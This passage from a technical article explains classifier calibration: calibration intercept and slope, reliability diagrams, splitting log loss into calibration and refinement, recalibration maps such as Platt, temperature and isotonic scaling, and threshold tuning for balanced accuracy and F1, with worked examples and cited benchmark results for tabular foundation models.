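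Researchers often fix the slope at 1 and fit only the intercept, which then measures whether the predicted risks are too high or too low on average. This intercept also depends on the scale of the log-odds. When events are rare, most log-odds are well below 0, so stretching them lowers the average risk. At an event rate of 10%, Ebrahim changed the temperature of two models by 0.1, and the intercept moved by about 0.2. A scale error can therefore be mistaken for an offset.

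With more than two classes, each class can have its own intercept and slope, as if the task were to separate that class from the rest. *How to develop, externally validate, and update multinomial prediction models* (2023) describes this shortcut and a fuller method that fits all the classes together. The shortcut has the advantage of not needing a reference class.

### Reliability diagrams for each class

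Predictions can still be miscalibrated when the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Van Calster and colleagues distinguish four increasingly strict levels of calibration. Mean calibration requires the average prediction to match the prevalence, and weak calibration also requires the correct intercept and slope. Moderate calibration requires predictions to match observed frequencies across the whole range, and strong calibration requires each prediction to equal the true probability for that case. A fitted line can have the right intercept and slope even when the real relationship is curved, and a reliability diagram would show the curve.

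The diagram should use the probability of the same class for every case. A top-label diagram, which uses the probability of the predicted class, mixes predicted positives and predicted negatives, so errors in opposite directions can cancel, as in the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. In a two-class task, one diagram is enough because the diagram for the other class is its mirror image. For the scores lowered by 3, every point lies above the diagonal, which indicates a downward offset.

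Splitting cases by their true class is a different procedure and can mislead. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. For the MedFuse model, the average ECE was 2.08 percentage points overall, 49.20 for patients who had the condition and 8.86 for those who did not. They conclude that the model is severely miscalibrated for the rarer class despite its low overall ECE.

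Some of that gap would appear even in a perfectly calibrated model. Among patients who have a condition, every outcome is positive, but a calibrated model gives many of them low probabilities if the condition is rare and hard to detect. In the calibrated example with 10% positives, the positive cases get an average probability of 0.47, which gives an apparent error of 0.53 against their outcomes of 1.

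Lechuga López and colleagues had each model abstain on the cases with the highest entropy, which should improve its performance on the rest. For many conditions it did not. MedFuse's ROC-AUC, averaged over rejection thresholds, was 0.705, compared with 0.739 on all cases. Models were often uncertain about correct predictions and confident about wrong ones. Part of the drop comes from a change in the mix of cases, since hardly any patients with the condition remain at strict thresholds.

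### Splitting log loss into calibration and refinement

Log loss mixes calibration with ranking, and Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, build on an older result that separates the two. Let $c_k$ be the share of class $k$ among all cases that receive the same prediction. Then

$$\text{log loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_k c_k \ln\frac{c_k}{p_k}\Big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k c_k \ln c_k\Big]}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

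The calibration error is the KL divergence between the observed shares and the predicted probabilities. The refinement error is the entropy of the observed shares, not of the predicted probabilities. It measures how much uncertainty about the class remains once the prediction is known, so it is low when the scores separate the classes well.

A strictly increasing transformation of the scores doesn't change the refinement error, because the same cases still share a score. In the example with equal classes, the refinement error is always 0.36, and the rest of the prediction entropy is calibration error. The calibration error is 0.15 when the scores are divided by 4, 0.08 when they are doubled and 0.48 when they are lowered by 3. The calibration error of 0.15 doesn't make decisions at the default threshold any worse, so even this split has to be read together with the decisions.

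Berta and colleagues prove that the calibration error equals how much the best possible recalibration would reduce the log loss. This suggests estimating it by fitting a recalibration map on some labelled cases, applying the map to others, and measuring how much their log loss falls. The remaining log loss is an estimate of the refinement error.

The estimate of refinement error is accurate only if the recalibration map can correct the miscalibration. Berta and colleagues favour temperature scaling for neural networks, and prove that it removes all the calibration error when scores are normally distributed and centred and the classes are equally common. They add that it needs an intercept otherwise. On the scores lowered by 3, temperature scaling reduces log loss from 0.84 to 0.56, so it would put the refinement error at 0.56 when the true value is 0.36. A researcher would then wrongly conclude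 that an intermediate layer lacked information, when the only problem was an offset in the decoder.

### Problems with binned calibration error

ECE depends on the choice of bins and is also biased. The formula takes the absolute difference in each bin, so random errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives ten cases a probability of 0.5. The share of positives among them will differ from 0.5 by 0.12 on average, just by chance. With 1,000 cases, the average difference is about 0.013.

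The test folds in PMLBmini are so small that an ECE computed on each one would be mostly noise. Pooling the predictions from all ten folds before binning would help, though the smallest datasets would still have only a few dozen cases.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compares dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and uses ECE only as a diagnostic. Methods that sort predictions into bins tended to score well on ECE while making the predictions worse overall. The paper ranks methods by how much they improve the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted probability and outcome. Like log loss, the Brier score gets worse if a method damages the ranking of cases, but it stays finite when a model is certain and wrong.

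### Telling the causes apart

All of these measurements need labelled cases that were not used to fit the decoder. The last measurement is balanced accuracy at two thresholds, the default and the best one found on a separate set of cases. If balanced accuracy is much higher at the second threshold, changing the threshold is enough to improve the decoder's decisions. If it is low at both, the decoder ranks the cases poorly.

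| Cause | Log loss compared with entropy | Intercept and slope | Balanced accuracy | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | Often higher, but can be equal or lower | Intercept far from 0, slope near 1 | Usually low at 0.5, high at the best threshold | High |
| Scale too small | Lower | Intercept near 0, slope above 1 | Same at both thresholds | High |
| Scale too large | Higher | Intercept near 0, slope below 1 | Same at both thresholds | High |
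| Imbalance alone | Equal | Intercept near 0, slope near 1 | Low at 0.5, high near the prevalence | High |
| Lost or missing information | Any | Any | Low at both thresholds | Low, even with a new decoder |

The entries for scale assume that the classes are about equally common. If the information is present but in a form the original decoder cannot use, the results look like the last row, except that a new decoder raises the ROC-AUC.

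Class imbalance can also make a scale error look like an offset. Suppose again that a middle layer's scores include the full effect of a 10% prevalence but only half of the evidence about each case. The fitted slope is 2 and the intercept is 2.20, even though the scores contain no offset. The intercept is large because it is the fitted log-odds for a case that scores 0, and few cases in such data score that high. A better check than the intercept alone is to put the log-odds of the prevalence, $b$, into the fitted line. If weak evidence is the only fault, then $\alpha + \beta b = b$, and here $2.20 - 2 \times 2.20$ equals −2.20. With a real offset, the two sides differ.

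A probe, a new decoder trained on a single table, can also suffer from class imbalance. In the theory of Lyu and colleagues, a linear classifier with many inputs and few training cases overfits both classes, but the rarer class loses more accuracy on new cases. A probe's low balanced accuracy on a rare class may therefore come from its training and not from the layer. A probe needs the same measurements as the original decoder before anyone uses it as the standard.

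## When does recalibration restore the decisions?

The calibration intercept and slope can correct scores as well as diagnose them. A researcher fits them on labelled cases, then applies the fitted line to every new score. This is one form of recalibration, which fits a map from the model's scores to better-calibrated probabilities without changing the model. Recalibration changes a decision only if it moves a case's probability across the threshold, so whether it helps an intermediate layer depends on the type of map and the threshold applied afterwards.

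### Maps for two classes

In the table, $z$ is a case's log-odds score, $p$ is its probability and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The other letters stand for numbers fitted on a calibration set, a group of labelled cases that the model was not trained on.

| Method | Recalibrated probability | Fitted numbers | Ranking | Can a case cross 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\sigma(\beta z)$ | 1 | Unchanged | No |
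| Platt scaling | $\sigma(\alpha + \beta z)$ | 2 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Beta calibration | $\sigma(a_0 + a_1 \ln p - a_2 \ln(1-p))$ | 3 | Unchanged | Yes |
| Quadratic scaling | $\sigma(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma z^2)$ | 3 | Can change | Yes |
| Isotonic regression | A step function of $p$ that never falls | Up to one per calibration case | Gains ties | Yes |

The first four methods fit their parameters by minimizing log loss on the calibration set. Temperature scaling changes only the scale, so it can't move a case across 0.5. Platt scaling adds an intercept, so it can correct an offset. Beta calibration can also stretch probabilities near 0 and near 1 by different amounts, and it reduces to Platt scaling when $a_1 = a_2$. These three methods preserve the ranking as long as the fitted slopes are positive.

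Platt scaling has the wrong shape when scores are normally distributed in each class but with different spreads. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration*, show that the true log-odds are then a quadratic function of the score, which motivates quadratic scaling. Suppose the classes are equally common, positives have mean +2 and standard deviation 1, and negatives have mean −2 and standard deviation 2. The true probability of being positive peaks at a score of 3.33 and then falls, so the correct map reverses the order of scores above 3.33, which no increasing map can do.

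Isotonic regression assumes only that the true probability never falls as the score rises. It finds the non-decreasing values with the smallest squared error against the labels. Wherever a positive case scores below a negative one, it pools neighbouring cases and assigns each the average of their labels. In the ten cases A to J from the first section, the five lowest scorers are all negative and get 0. Cases E and D are positive, but C is negative and scores higher, so all three get 2/3. Cases B and A get 1. At a threshold of 0.5, balanced accuracy rises from 0.625 to 0.917, the highest that any threshold on the original scores could achieve.

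The ROC-AUC on these ten cases also rises, from 0.917 to 0.958, because C used to outrank D and E and now ties with them. That gain is partly an artefact of fitting and testing on the same cases. On new cases, ties can hide real differences, and *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) warns that isotonic regression can disrupt the ranking when the calibration set is small. The fitted probabilities also include 0 and 1, and the log loss becomes infinite if even one new case given a probability of 0 is positive. Centred isotonic regression, a variant, joins the middles of the steps with straight lines, which removes most of the ties.

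### Platt scaling on the shifted scores

In the example with normally distributed scores and equally common classes, lowering every score by 3 cut balanced accuracy from 0.841 to 0.651. Given enough labelled cases, Platt scaling estimates the intercept of 3 needed to undo this shift, and balanced accuracy returns to 0.841 at the default threshold. Dividing the scores by 3.4 as well doesn't change the recalibrated result, because Platt scaling also fits the slope.

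Temperature scaling has only the slope to work with, so balanced accuracy stays at 0.651.

Correcting an offset this large takes few labels. Near the threshold, the standard error of the fitted log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{0.112\,n}$ for $n$ calibration cases, where 0.112 is the average of $p(1-p)$ over the cases in this example. The loss of balanced accuracy grows roughly with the square of the remaining offset, so the expected remaining loss is about $0.27/n$. This is about 0.01 with 30 calibration cases and 0.003 with 100, compared with the 0.19 lost to the original offset. These large-sample approximations assume equally common classes. If positives are rare, a calibration set of the same size contains few of them, so the estimate is less precise.

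### Recalibration can lower balanced accuracy

The default threshold was the best one for balanced accuracy in the previous example because the classes were equal in size, but it is not the best at a prevalence of 10%. Perfect recalibration produces the same probabilities whatever offset the scores had before, so every row of the table has the same results after recalibration.

| Scores before recalibration, 10% positives | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 before | At 0.5 after | At 0.1 after |
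|---|---|---|---|
| Already calibrated | 0.721 | 0.721 | 0.841 |
| Too low by 0.80 | 0.651 | 0.721 | 0.841 |
| Too high by 2.20 | 0.841 | 0.721 | 0.841 |

In the last row, recalibration raises plain accuracy but lowers balanced accuracy. Correcting the overstated risks moves many positives below 0.5.

Recalibrating the probabilities and choosing a threshold are therefore separate steps. After recalibrating, a user who wants high balanced accuracy should set the threshold at the prevalence. The user can get the same decisions with a threshold of 0.5 by subtracting the log-odds of the prevalence from every recalibrated score, or by fitting Platt scaling with the cases weighted so that each class has the same total weight. However, the scores from these two methods no longer match observed frequencies.

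Users with other goals need other thresholds. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, set out the standard rule for a calibrated model that informs a medical treatment. Let $P$ be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease and $L$ the harm of treating one who doesn't. The best threshold $t$ satisfies

$$\frac{1-t}{t} = \frac{P}{L}$$

One set of published values for colorectal cancer gives a benefit of 89 and a harm of 1, so the threshold is 1/90, or about 1.1%. A threshold of 0.5 is right only when the benefit and harm are equal.

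If a user needs only one yes-or-no decision, choosing a threshold on the raw scores can work as well as recalibrating them, since neither Platt scaling nor beta calibration changes the ranking. Recalibration is more useful when several decisions depend on the same prediction. Rothblum and Yona describe a single risk score used to decide both whether to prescribe a drug with few side effects and whether to perform a dangerous operation. Once the score is calibrated, the threshold for each decision can be calculated from the relative harm of its false positives and false negatives, without further fitting.

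Some miscalibration usually remains after recalibration. Rothblum and Yona derive the threshold that minimises the worst-case loss when the size of the calibration error is known but its direction is not. It differs from the usual threshold when one kind of wrong decision is sufficiently worse than the other. Suppose the threshold for a calibrated model is 5%, so the benefit of treating a patient who needs it is 19 times the harm of treating one who doesn't. If a patient's predicted risk of 4% is too low, withholding treatment could do far more harm than treating unnecessarily, so the threshold in this example would be lower than 5%.

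### Maps for several classes

With $K$ classes, let $z_k$ be the model's output for class $k$. The common recalibration methods replace each $z_k$ with a new value and then apply the softmax function.

| Method | New output for class $k$ | Fitted numbers | With 10 classes | Can the predicted class change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | $\beta z_k$ | 1 | 1 | No |
| Vector scaling | $\alpha_k + \beta_k z_k$ | $2K$ | 20 | Yes |
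| Matrix scaling | $\alpha_k + \sum_j W_{kj} z_j$ | $K(K+1)$ | 110 | Yes |

The intercepts in vector scaling can undo the error in the earlier three-case example, where an extra 1.10 on class B's output caused a wrong decision. Matrix scaling also lets the output for one class depend on the outputs for the others. For balanced accuracy, the user still has to correct the recalibrated probabilities for each class's prevalence.

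The extra flexibility is risky when the calibration set is small. Berta and colleagues tested these methods on 1,365 multiclass experiments, which combined 7 models, 65 tabular datasets and 3 data splits. On average, temperature scaling lowered log loss by 0.015, and ordinary vector scaling lowered it by 0.005. Matrix scaling raised it by 0.064, and made predictions worse on almost half of the datasets. (The original code by Guo and colleagues, who popularised temperature scaling in 2017, also raised log loss, by 0.028, because its optimiser stopped too early. They have since fixed it.)

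Berta and colleagues' remedy, structured matrix scaling, first applies temperature scaling and then fits the full matrix with separate penalties on the intercepts, the diagonal and the off-diagonal entries. The penalties weaken as the calibration set grows, so the method stays close to temperature scaling when there are few cases. It lowered log loss by 0.021 on average and was the only method to beat all the others by a statistically significant margin.

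Fitting even one parameter can overfit a very small calibration set. If every calibration case is classified correctly, log loss keeps falling as the scores are scaled up, so the best-fitting temperature makes every prediction certain. To prevent this, Berta and colleagues smooth the labels when they fit the temperature.

### How much do finished classifiers gain?

Most evidence on recalibration comes from the final predictions of finished models. The largest comparison is the CalArena benchmark of Berta and colleagues, whose tabular tests include several models from the earlier sections. One group of tests covers 314 combinations of 30 two-class datasets and 11 strong models, including versions of TabPFN, TabICL, TabDPT and LimiX. The table shows the average improvement, which is negative where predictions got worse.

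| Method | Brier score | Log loss | Accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic scaling | 0.0025 | 0.014 | 0.11 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.0025 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| Beta calibration | 0.0025 | 0.014 | 0.11 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0015 | −0.029 | 0.05 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0014 | 0.012 | 0.00 |
| Platt scaling on probabilities | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 0.04 |

The gains were small, and they varied so much between datasets that the 95% confidence intervals included zero for every method and measure. They were even smaller in 84 multiclass experiments with strong tabular models, where the best method improved the Brier score by 0.0003.

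Scikit-learn's version of Platt scaling applies the logistic function to the probability $p$, while the other version applies it to the log-odds. No choice of parameters makes the scikit-learn formula return $p$ unchanged, so it distorts the probabilities of even a perfectly calibrated model, which probably explains its worse results. Users who see only a model's probabilities can convert them to log-odds first. In CalArena's tests on image classifiers, working from probabilities was never significantly worse than working from the raw outputs.

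Image classifiers gained far more. Over 13 two-class experiments, Platt scaling on log-odds improved the Brier score by 0.034 and log loss by 1.02, but raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Temperature scaling improved log loss by about as much and left accuracy unchanged, because it cannot change which class has the higher score.

Recalibration can remove only calibration error, because no function applied to a model's predictions can lower its refinement error, as Berta and colleagues point out. *Rethinking Early Stopping*, by some of the same researchers, therefore proposes stopping training when refinement error is lowest and repairing calibration afterwards. By the same reasoning, a fair comparison of layers would use each layer's log loss after recalibration, because the raw log loss penalises a layer for an offset that two fitted numbers could remove.

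CalArena also provides evidence for preserving the ranking. It used CatBoost, a general-purpose tree model, as the recalibration map. Forcing the map to be increasing improved the predictions, and also keeping the trees small improved them further.

Platt scaling did less well in *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026), which tested five recalibration methods on 21 classifiers, using the two-class tasks in TabArena. Platt scaling lowered log loss in 49.8% of cases, and beta calibration did so in 67.1%. On average, beta calibration lowered log loss by 13.7%, and Venn–Abers, a method built on isotonic regression, lowered it by 14.2%. Part of the disagreement with CalArena may come from the studies using different versions of Platt scaling. The studies also used their data differently. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration cases out of the training data, so the recalibrated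 models had less to learn from.

The threshold stayed at 0.5 throughout, and the largest average gain in accuracy was 0.008%. Strong models such as TabICL and CatBoost seldom benefited from recalibration, although TabPFN v2 did better with beta calibration than without it. Every recalibration method except beta calibration slightly lowered average ROC-AUC.

CalArena did not measure balanced accuracy, and near-constant accuracy is weak evidence about it. When the classes are imbalanced, a map can raise sensitivity and lower specificity with little effect on accuracy. The average gains are also weak evidence about intermediate layers. Training has already corrected most offsets in a finished model's predictions, but the original decoder's predictions from a middle layer may be off by several units of log-odds.

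Models with a deliberate offset are a closer comparison. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) examines classifiers that predict which customers will leave a telecoms company, trained with extra weight on the rarer class. Over 15 random seeds, isotonic regression was the best method for four of the five leading models, and Platt scaling halved the expected calibration error (ECE) of the two worst-calibrated ones. Temperature scaling failed, which the paper attributes to the two-peaked distribution of probabilities that class weighting produces. The offset is another likely reason, because class weighting raises the probabilities of the rarer class and rescaling alone can't undo that.

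Temperature scaling also did little for MedFuse, the intensive-care model that Lechuga López and colleagues tested. Its average ECE fell from 2.08 to 1.97 percentage points. Giving the rarer class more weight during training more than doubled the ECE, to 4.88, but the resulting probabilities were better for choosing which cases to keep, raising the ROC-AUC averaged over rejection thresholds from 0.705 to 0.764.

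### Shrunken predictions in regression

Platt scaling has a version for regression, which replaces the model's prediction $\hat{y}$ with $a\hat{y} + b$, where $a$ and $b$ are fitted on held-out cases. This corrects the scale and offset of the predictions and, if $a$ is positive, keeps their order. Cannistraci and Vogt applied it to the tabular models in which they had replaced all but one layer, because those models' predictions had shrunk towards the average.

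They measured performance by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions explain. The table gives medians over 41 datasets for one random split. The spread column compares the standard deviation of the compressed model's predictions with that of the full model's.

| Model | Spread | Loss of $R^2$ | Loss after recalibration | Rank correlation, full model | Rank correlation, one layer kept |
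|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimiX-16M | 0.22 | 0.556 | 0.139 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| TabPFNv2 | 0.48 | 0.333 | 0.164 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| TabICL | 0.71 | 0.095 | 0.060 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| TabPFN-3 | 0.72 | 0.139 | 0.093 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| TabDPT | 0.71 | 0.445 | 0.337 | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| TabFM | 0.94 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Recalibration recovered three quarters of LimiX-16M's loss, because the model's predictions had shrunk drastically but kept much of their order. TabDPT's predictions had shrunk much less, and most of its loss came from worse ordering. On the datasets where the loss exceeded 0.05, the typical share recovered was between 33% and 40% for TabPFNv2, TabPFN-3 and TabICL, but only 5% for TabDPT. Cannistraci and Vogt conclude that, except in LimiX-16M, most of the loss comes from worse ordering, and the change of scale causes a smaller part that can be repaired.

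On the data used to fit the map, the best $a$ and $b$ give an $R^2$ equal to the squared correlation between the predictions and the true values. If the correlation has fallen to 0.6, no choice of scale and offset can explain more than 36% of the variation in the true values.

### Recalibrating the original decoder at each layer

None of the layer-by-layer studies of tabular models described so far recalibrated the original decoder's predictions and then measured the decisions again, so it is still unknown whether Platt scaling would close the gap at a middle layer. Testing this would require fitting only two numbers per layer, and the test should use the prevalence as the threshold for both decoders. If the gap comes from an offset, the recalibrated original decoder should match the layer-specific one. Any remaining gap would point to a difference in the shapes of the two ROC curves.

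Like a probe, a recalibration map needs rows whose labels are hidden from the model, which leaves the model with fewer labeled examples. Alternatively, the user can cross-validate, hiding a different part of the labels in each of several runs and collecting the held-out scores. In the structured matrix scaling experiments, the maps were fitted on predictions from eight-fold cross-validation. For tabular foundation models, the extra runs require a lot of computation. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that recalibration greatly increased TabICL's computation during training, because the model has to make predictions for the calibration rows.

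If a layer's offset is the same for every table, researchers could fit one intercept and slope per layer on synthetic tables, and users would need no calibration labels. Otherwise, each table needs its own fit. Cannistraci and Vogt's linear maps transferred poorly between datasets, which suggests that some of the mismatch varies between tables, but their maps did much more than correct an offset.

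The prevalence also has to be the same in use as in the calibration data, or the user has to correct for the difference. Suppose a researcher fits Platt scaling on data with equal classes and then applies it where 10% of cases are positive, while the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. Every log-odds score is then too high by 2.20. At a threshold of 0.5, balanced accuracy is still 0.841. But if the user lowers the threshold to 0.1 to match the new prevalence and leaves the probabilities uncorrected, balanced accuracy drops to 0.721. Subtracting 2.20 from every score first makes 0.1 the right threshold.

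Recalibration also can't make up for a layer's weaker ranking of cases. With one layer kept, TabPFNv2 had an average ROC-AUC of 0.797 and a balanced accuracy of 0.626 on two-class tasks. If the scores within each class were normally distributed with equal spreads, the best threshold would give a balanced accuracy of about 0.72, compared with about 0.78 for the full model, whose ROC-AUC was 0.858. An offset may therefore account for much of the compressed model's loss, but correcting it perfectly would still leave that model behind the full one.

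## When does tuning the decision threshold work?

A user who needs only one yes-or-no decision can leave the scores as they are and move the threshold. If a layer's log-odds are all 3 too low, lowering the threshold by 3 gives the same decisions as adding 3 to every score. The user can find the new threshold by searching over labelled cases. If the model is calibrated, the user can instead set the threshold to the prevalence, which is then the best threshold for balanced accuracy.

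### Searching on held-out data

In *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, Musayev (2026) used a typical threshold search on 45 two-class tasks. Musayev split each dataset into three parts and used each in turn as test data, then trained the model on three quarters of the remaining cases and used the last quarter only to choose the threshold. On that quarter, Musayev tried thresholds from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 and applied the best one to the test data.

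The separate test data are necessary because the chosen threshold performed best partly by luck, so its results on the cases used to choose it are too good on average. Choosing the threshold on the training cases causes a different problem, because a model's scores are usually more extreme for those cases than for new ones.

With a tabular foundation model, the user must hide the labels of the rows used for the search from the model, as with recalibration. Scikit-learn includes a tool that searches for a threshold by cross-validation, which avoids setting aside a fixed part of a small table. In one of scikit-learn's examples, accepting a bad credit risk costs a bank five times as much as rejecting a good one, and the tool picks the threshold with the lowest total cost. A calibrated model would not need a search, because the best threshold on the probability of bad credit is 1/(1 + 5), or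 about 0.17.

### How many positives does a search need?

In the example with normally distributed scores (means of +2 and −2, standard deviation 2), a log-odds threshold of 0 gives the best balanced accuracy. About 15% of positives and 9% of negatives score between 0 and 1, so raising the threshold to 1 lowers balanced accuracy by half the difference between those percentages, or 0.029.

Suppose the held-out data contain 20 positives and 180 negatives. The measured difference between the two thresholds has a standard error of 0.041, which is larger than the difference itself. Nearly all of this error comes from having only 20 positives. With about 160 positives and 1,440 negatives, the difference would be twice its standard error.

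A search compares many thresholds and picks the one that scores best on the sample, so its choice depends partly on chance. The table shows how far that choice typically is from the best threshold in this example, which has nine negatives for every positive. The figures come from a large-sample approximation and are rough for the smallest samples.

| Positives in the held-out data | Typical error of the searched threshold (log-odds) | Average loss of balanced accuracy |
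|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.019 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.012 |
| 50 | 0.5 | 0.006 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.004 |

The typical error in the tuned threshold shrinks only with the cube root of the number of positives, so halving the loss of balanced accuracy takes almost three times as many positives.

Setting the threshold to the prevalence avoids this loss if the model is calibrated. If the scores have a small offset, the loss is about 0.03 times the square of the offset, so the two methods perform equally well when the offset equals the typical error in the table. With 20 held-out positives, searching is better only if the offset is larger than about 0.6. An original decoder applied to a middle layer may be off by several units, in which case even a search with five positives would recover most of the lost balanced accuracy. For a finished model with a small offset, the same search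 could reduce balanced accuracy.

Platt scaling followed by a threshold at the prevalence uses the labels more efficiently than searching for a threshold directly, because it fits a logistic curve to all the scores, while a search depends mostly on the few cases near the threshold. With 100 held-out cases, half of them positive, the expected loss is about 0.003 for Platt scaling and 0.010 for a search. Unlike a search, Platt scaling relies on the logistic curve being a good fit.

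In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) tested cutoff selection on real data from a depression questionnaire. They treated 44,503 participants from 100 studies, 10% of whom had major depression, as a complete population and drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes. In each sample, they chose the cutoff that maximised sensitivity plus specificity, which also maximises balanced accuracy. The chosen cutoffs varied from sample to sample, and the samples overstated the questionnaire's sensitivity, most of all when they were small.

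An earlier study that they cite did the same with a questionnaire for postnatal depression. With 100 participants per sample, the best cutoff ranged from 5 to 17 points across samples, and estimated sensitivity was 7 percentage points too high on average. With 1,000 participants, the cutoff ranged from 8 to 13 points, and estimated sensitivity was 1 percentage point too high on average. Published studies are usually closer to the smaller size. In a review of 172 of them, the median study had about 20 cases of depression.

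The tables in PMLBmini, where Balef and colleagues found part of the gap between ROC-AUC and balanced accuracy, are often smaller still. Holding out a quarter of a 32-row table leaves eight rows, of which about four are positive if the classes are equally common. Using the same rows to choose both a threshold and the best of 12 layers makes the result depend even more on chance.

### TabPFN-2.5 with the threshold at the prevalence

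McDowell and colleagues set the threshold to the rarer class's share of the labelled rows instead of searching for one. They gave TabPFN-2.5 between 100 and 1,000 labelled rows, of which 5% to 30% belonged to the rarer class. With 100 rows and a 5% share, there are only five positives, too few to set any aside for a search.

They compared this threshold with three ways of balancing the labelled rows. Downsampling discards rows of the common class until the classes are the same size, oversampling repeats rows of the rare class, and the third method adds artificial rare-class rows generated by TabPFGen. The table gives averages over 11 datasets. Worst-class accuracy is the lower of sensitivity and specificity.

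| Correction | Balanced accuracy | Worst-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.710 | 0.446 |
| Threshold at the prevalence | 0.793 | 0.729 |
| Downsampling | 0.779 | 0.737 |
| Artificial rows | 0.691 | 0.407 |
| Oversampling | 0.621 | 0.259 |

Moving the threshold gave the highest balanced accuracy on all 11 datasets. Downsampling came close and also reduces TabPFN's computation, which grows with the square of the number of labelled rows. Oversampling made results worse, which McDowell and colleagues attribute to the model overfitting the repeated rows.

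Their evidence for a bias towards the common class is that calibration curves rise further above the diagonal as the labelled rows become more imbalanced. But their test sets have 500 cases of each class, which would make even a well-calibrated model look biased. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for data with 10% positives and is tested on data with 50%. The change multiplies every case's odds of being positive by nine, so cases to which the model gives a probability of 0.1 are positive half of the time, and cases at 0.3 are positive 79% of the time. The curve then lies above the diagonal, as it would for a biased model. To find a real bias, a researcher would have to check whether the curve rises by more than this factor implies, or use a test set with the same prevalence as the labelled rows.

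The success of the prevalence as a threshold is evidence against a large extra bias in the model, because such a bias would move the best threshold away from the prevalence. On one chess dataset, kr-vs-kp, McDowell and colleagues tried a range of thresholds with 500 labelled rows, and balanced accuracy peaked close to the prevalence at each of four levels of imbalance.

Their experiments also show two limits. On numerai28.6, a dataset of financial predictions, the new threshold raised balanced accuracy only from 0.500 to 0.504, because the model had learned almost nothing that separates the classes. Imbalance can also damage the ranking, which moving the threshold can't fix. With 25 labelled rows from the chess dataset, ROC-AUC was clearly lower when 10% of them were positive than when half were, because the model saw only two or three positives.

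Setting the threshold at the prevalence won't correct for miscalibrated scores when the original decoder is applied to a middle layer. If 10% of cases are positive and every log-odds score is 3 too low, a threshold of 0.1 gives a balanced accuracy of 0.651, while the best threshold gives 0.841. Either the threshold has to be found by search, or the scores have to be recalibrated first.

### Does calibration error predict the gain?

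Measuring calibration error takes no search, so it would be convenient if a low error meant that the default threshold was good enough. Musayev tested this with four kinds of model on the 45 tasks, 2,025 model fits in total. The measure was F1, which combines recall (another name for sensitivity) with precision, the share of flagged cases that are really positive:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + \mathrm{FP} + \mathrm{FN}}$$

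Tuning the threshold raised F1 by an average of 0.059 (median 0.026) across 180 combinations of task and model. It raised F1 in 138 of them and lowered it in 31. Random forests gained the most, at 0.101, and neural networks the least, at 0.035. The gain depended strongly on the class ratio.

| Positives to negatives | Average change in F1 | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1:5 | −0.009 | 48 |
| 1:5 to 1:15 | +0.045 | 192 |
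| 1:15 to 1:40 | +0.120 | 84 |
| 1:40 to 1:100 | +0.100 | 72 |
| Above 1:100 | +0.045 | 144 |

Expected calibration error did not predict the gain from tuning the threshold; the correlation between them was −0.087 over 540 runs. The neural networks had by far the largest calibration error, 0.086 compared with 0.012 to 0.027 for the other models, but gained least. Musayev concludes that practitioners should always tune the threshold, because the search takes little compute and there is no good way to tell in advance whether it will help.

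Theory predicts the missing correlation. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that a calibrated model reaches its highest F1 at a threshold equal to half that F1. Since F1 can't exceed 1, this threshold is never above 0.5, and it is far below 0.5 when the best achievable F1 is low. A perfectly calibrated model can therefore gain a lot from tuning. In the normal example with calibrated scores, the gain depends only on the class ratio.

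| Positives to negatives | F1 at 0.5 | Best F1 | Threshold for the best F1 | Balanced accuracy at 0.5 | Balanced accuracy at the prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.841 | 0.844 | 0.42 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| 1:9 | 0.568 | 0.612 | 0.31 | 0.721 | 0.841 |
| 1:30 | 0.360 | 0.461 | 0.23 | 0.619 | 0.841 |
| 1:150 | 0.120 | 0.278 | 0.14 | 0.533 | 0.841 |

The calibration error is 0 in every row, while the gain in F1 ranges from 0.003 to 0.158. Conversely, a scale error raises the calibration error, but when the classes are equally common it does not change the best threshold for balanced accuracy. When positives are rare, most cases score close to 0, so an average over all cases barely reflects the probabilities near the threshold.

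With equal classes, the possible gain of 0.003 is smaller than the loss a noisy search can cause, which may explain the slight fall Musayev found below 1:5. That result comes from only four tasks, one from a breast cancer dataset and three from a wine dataset.

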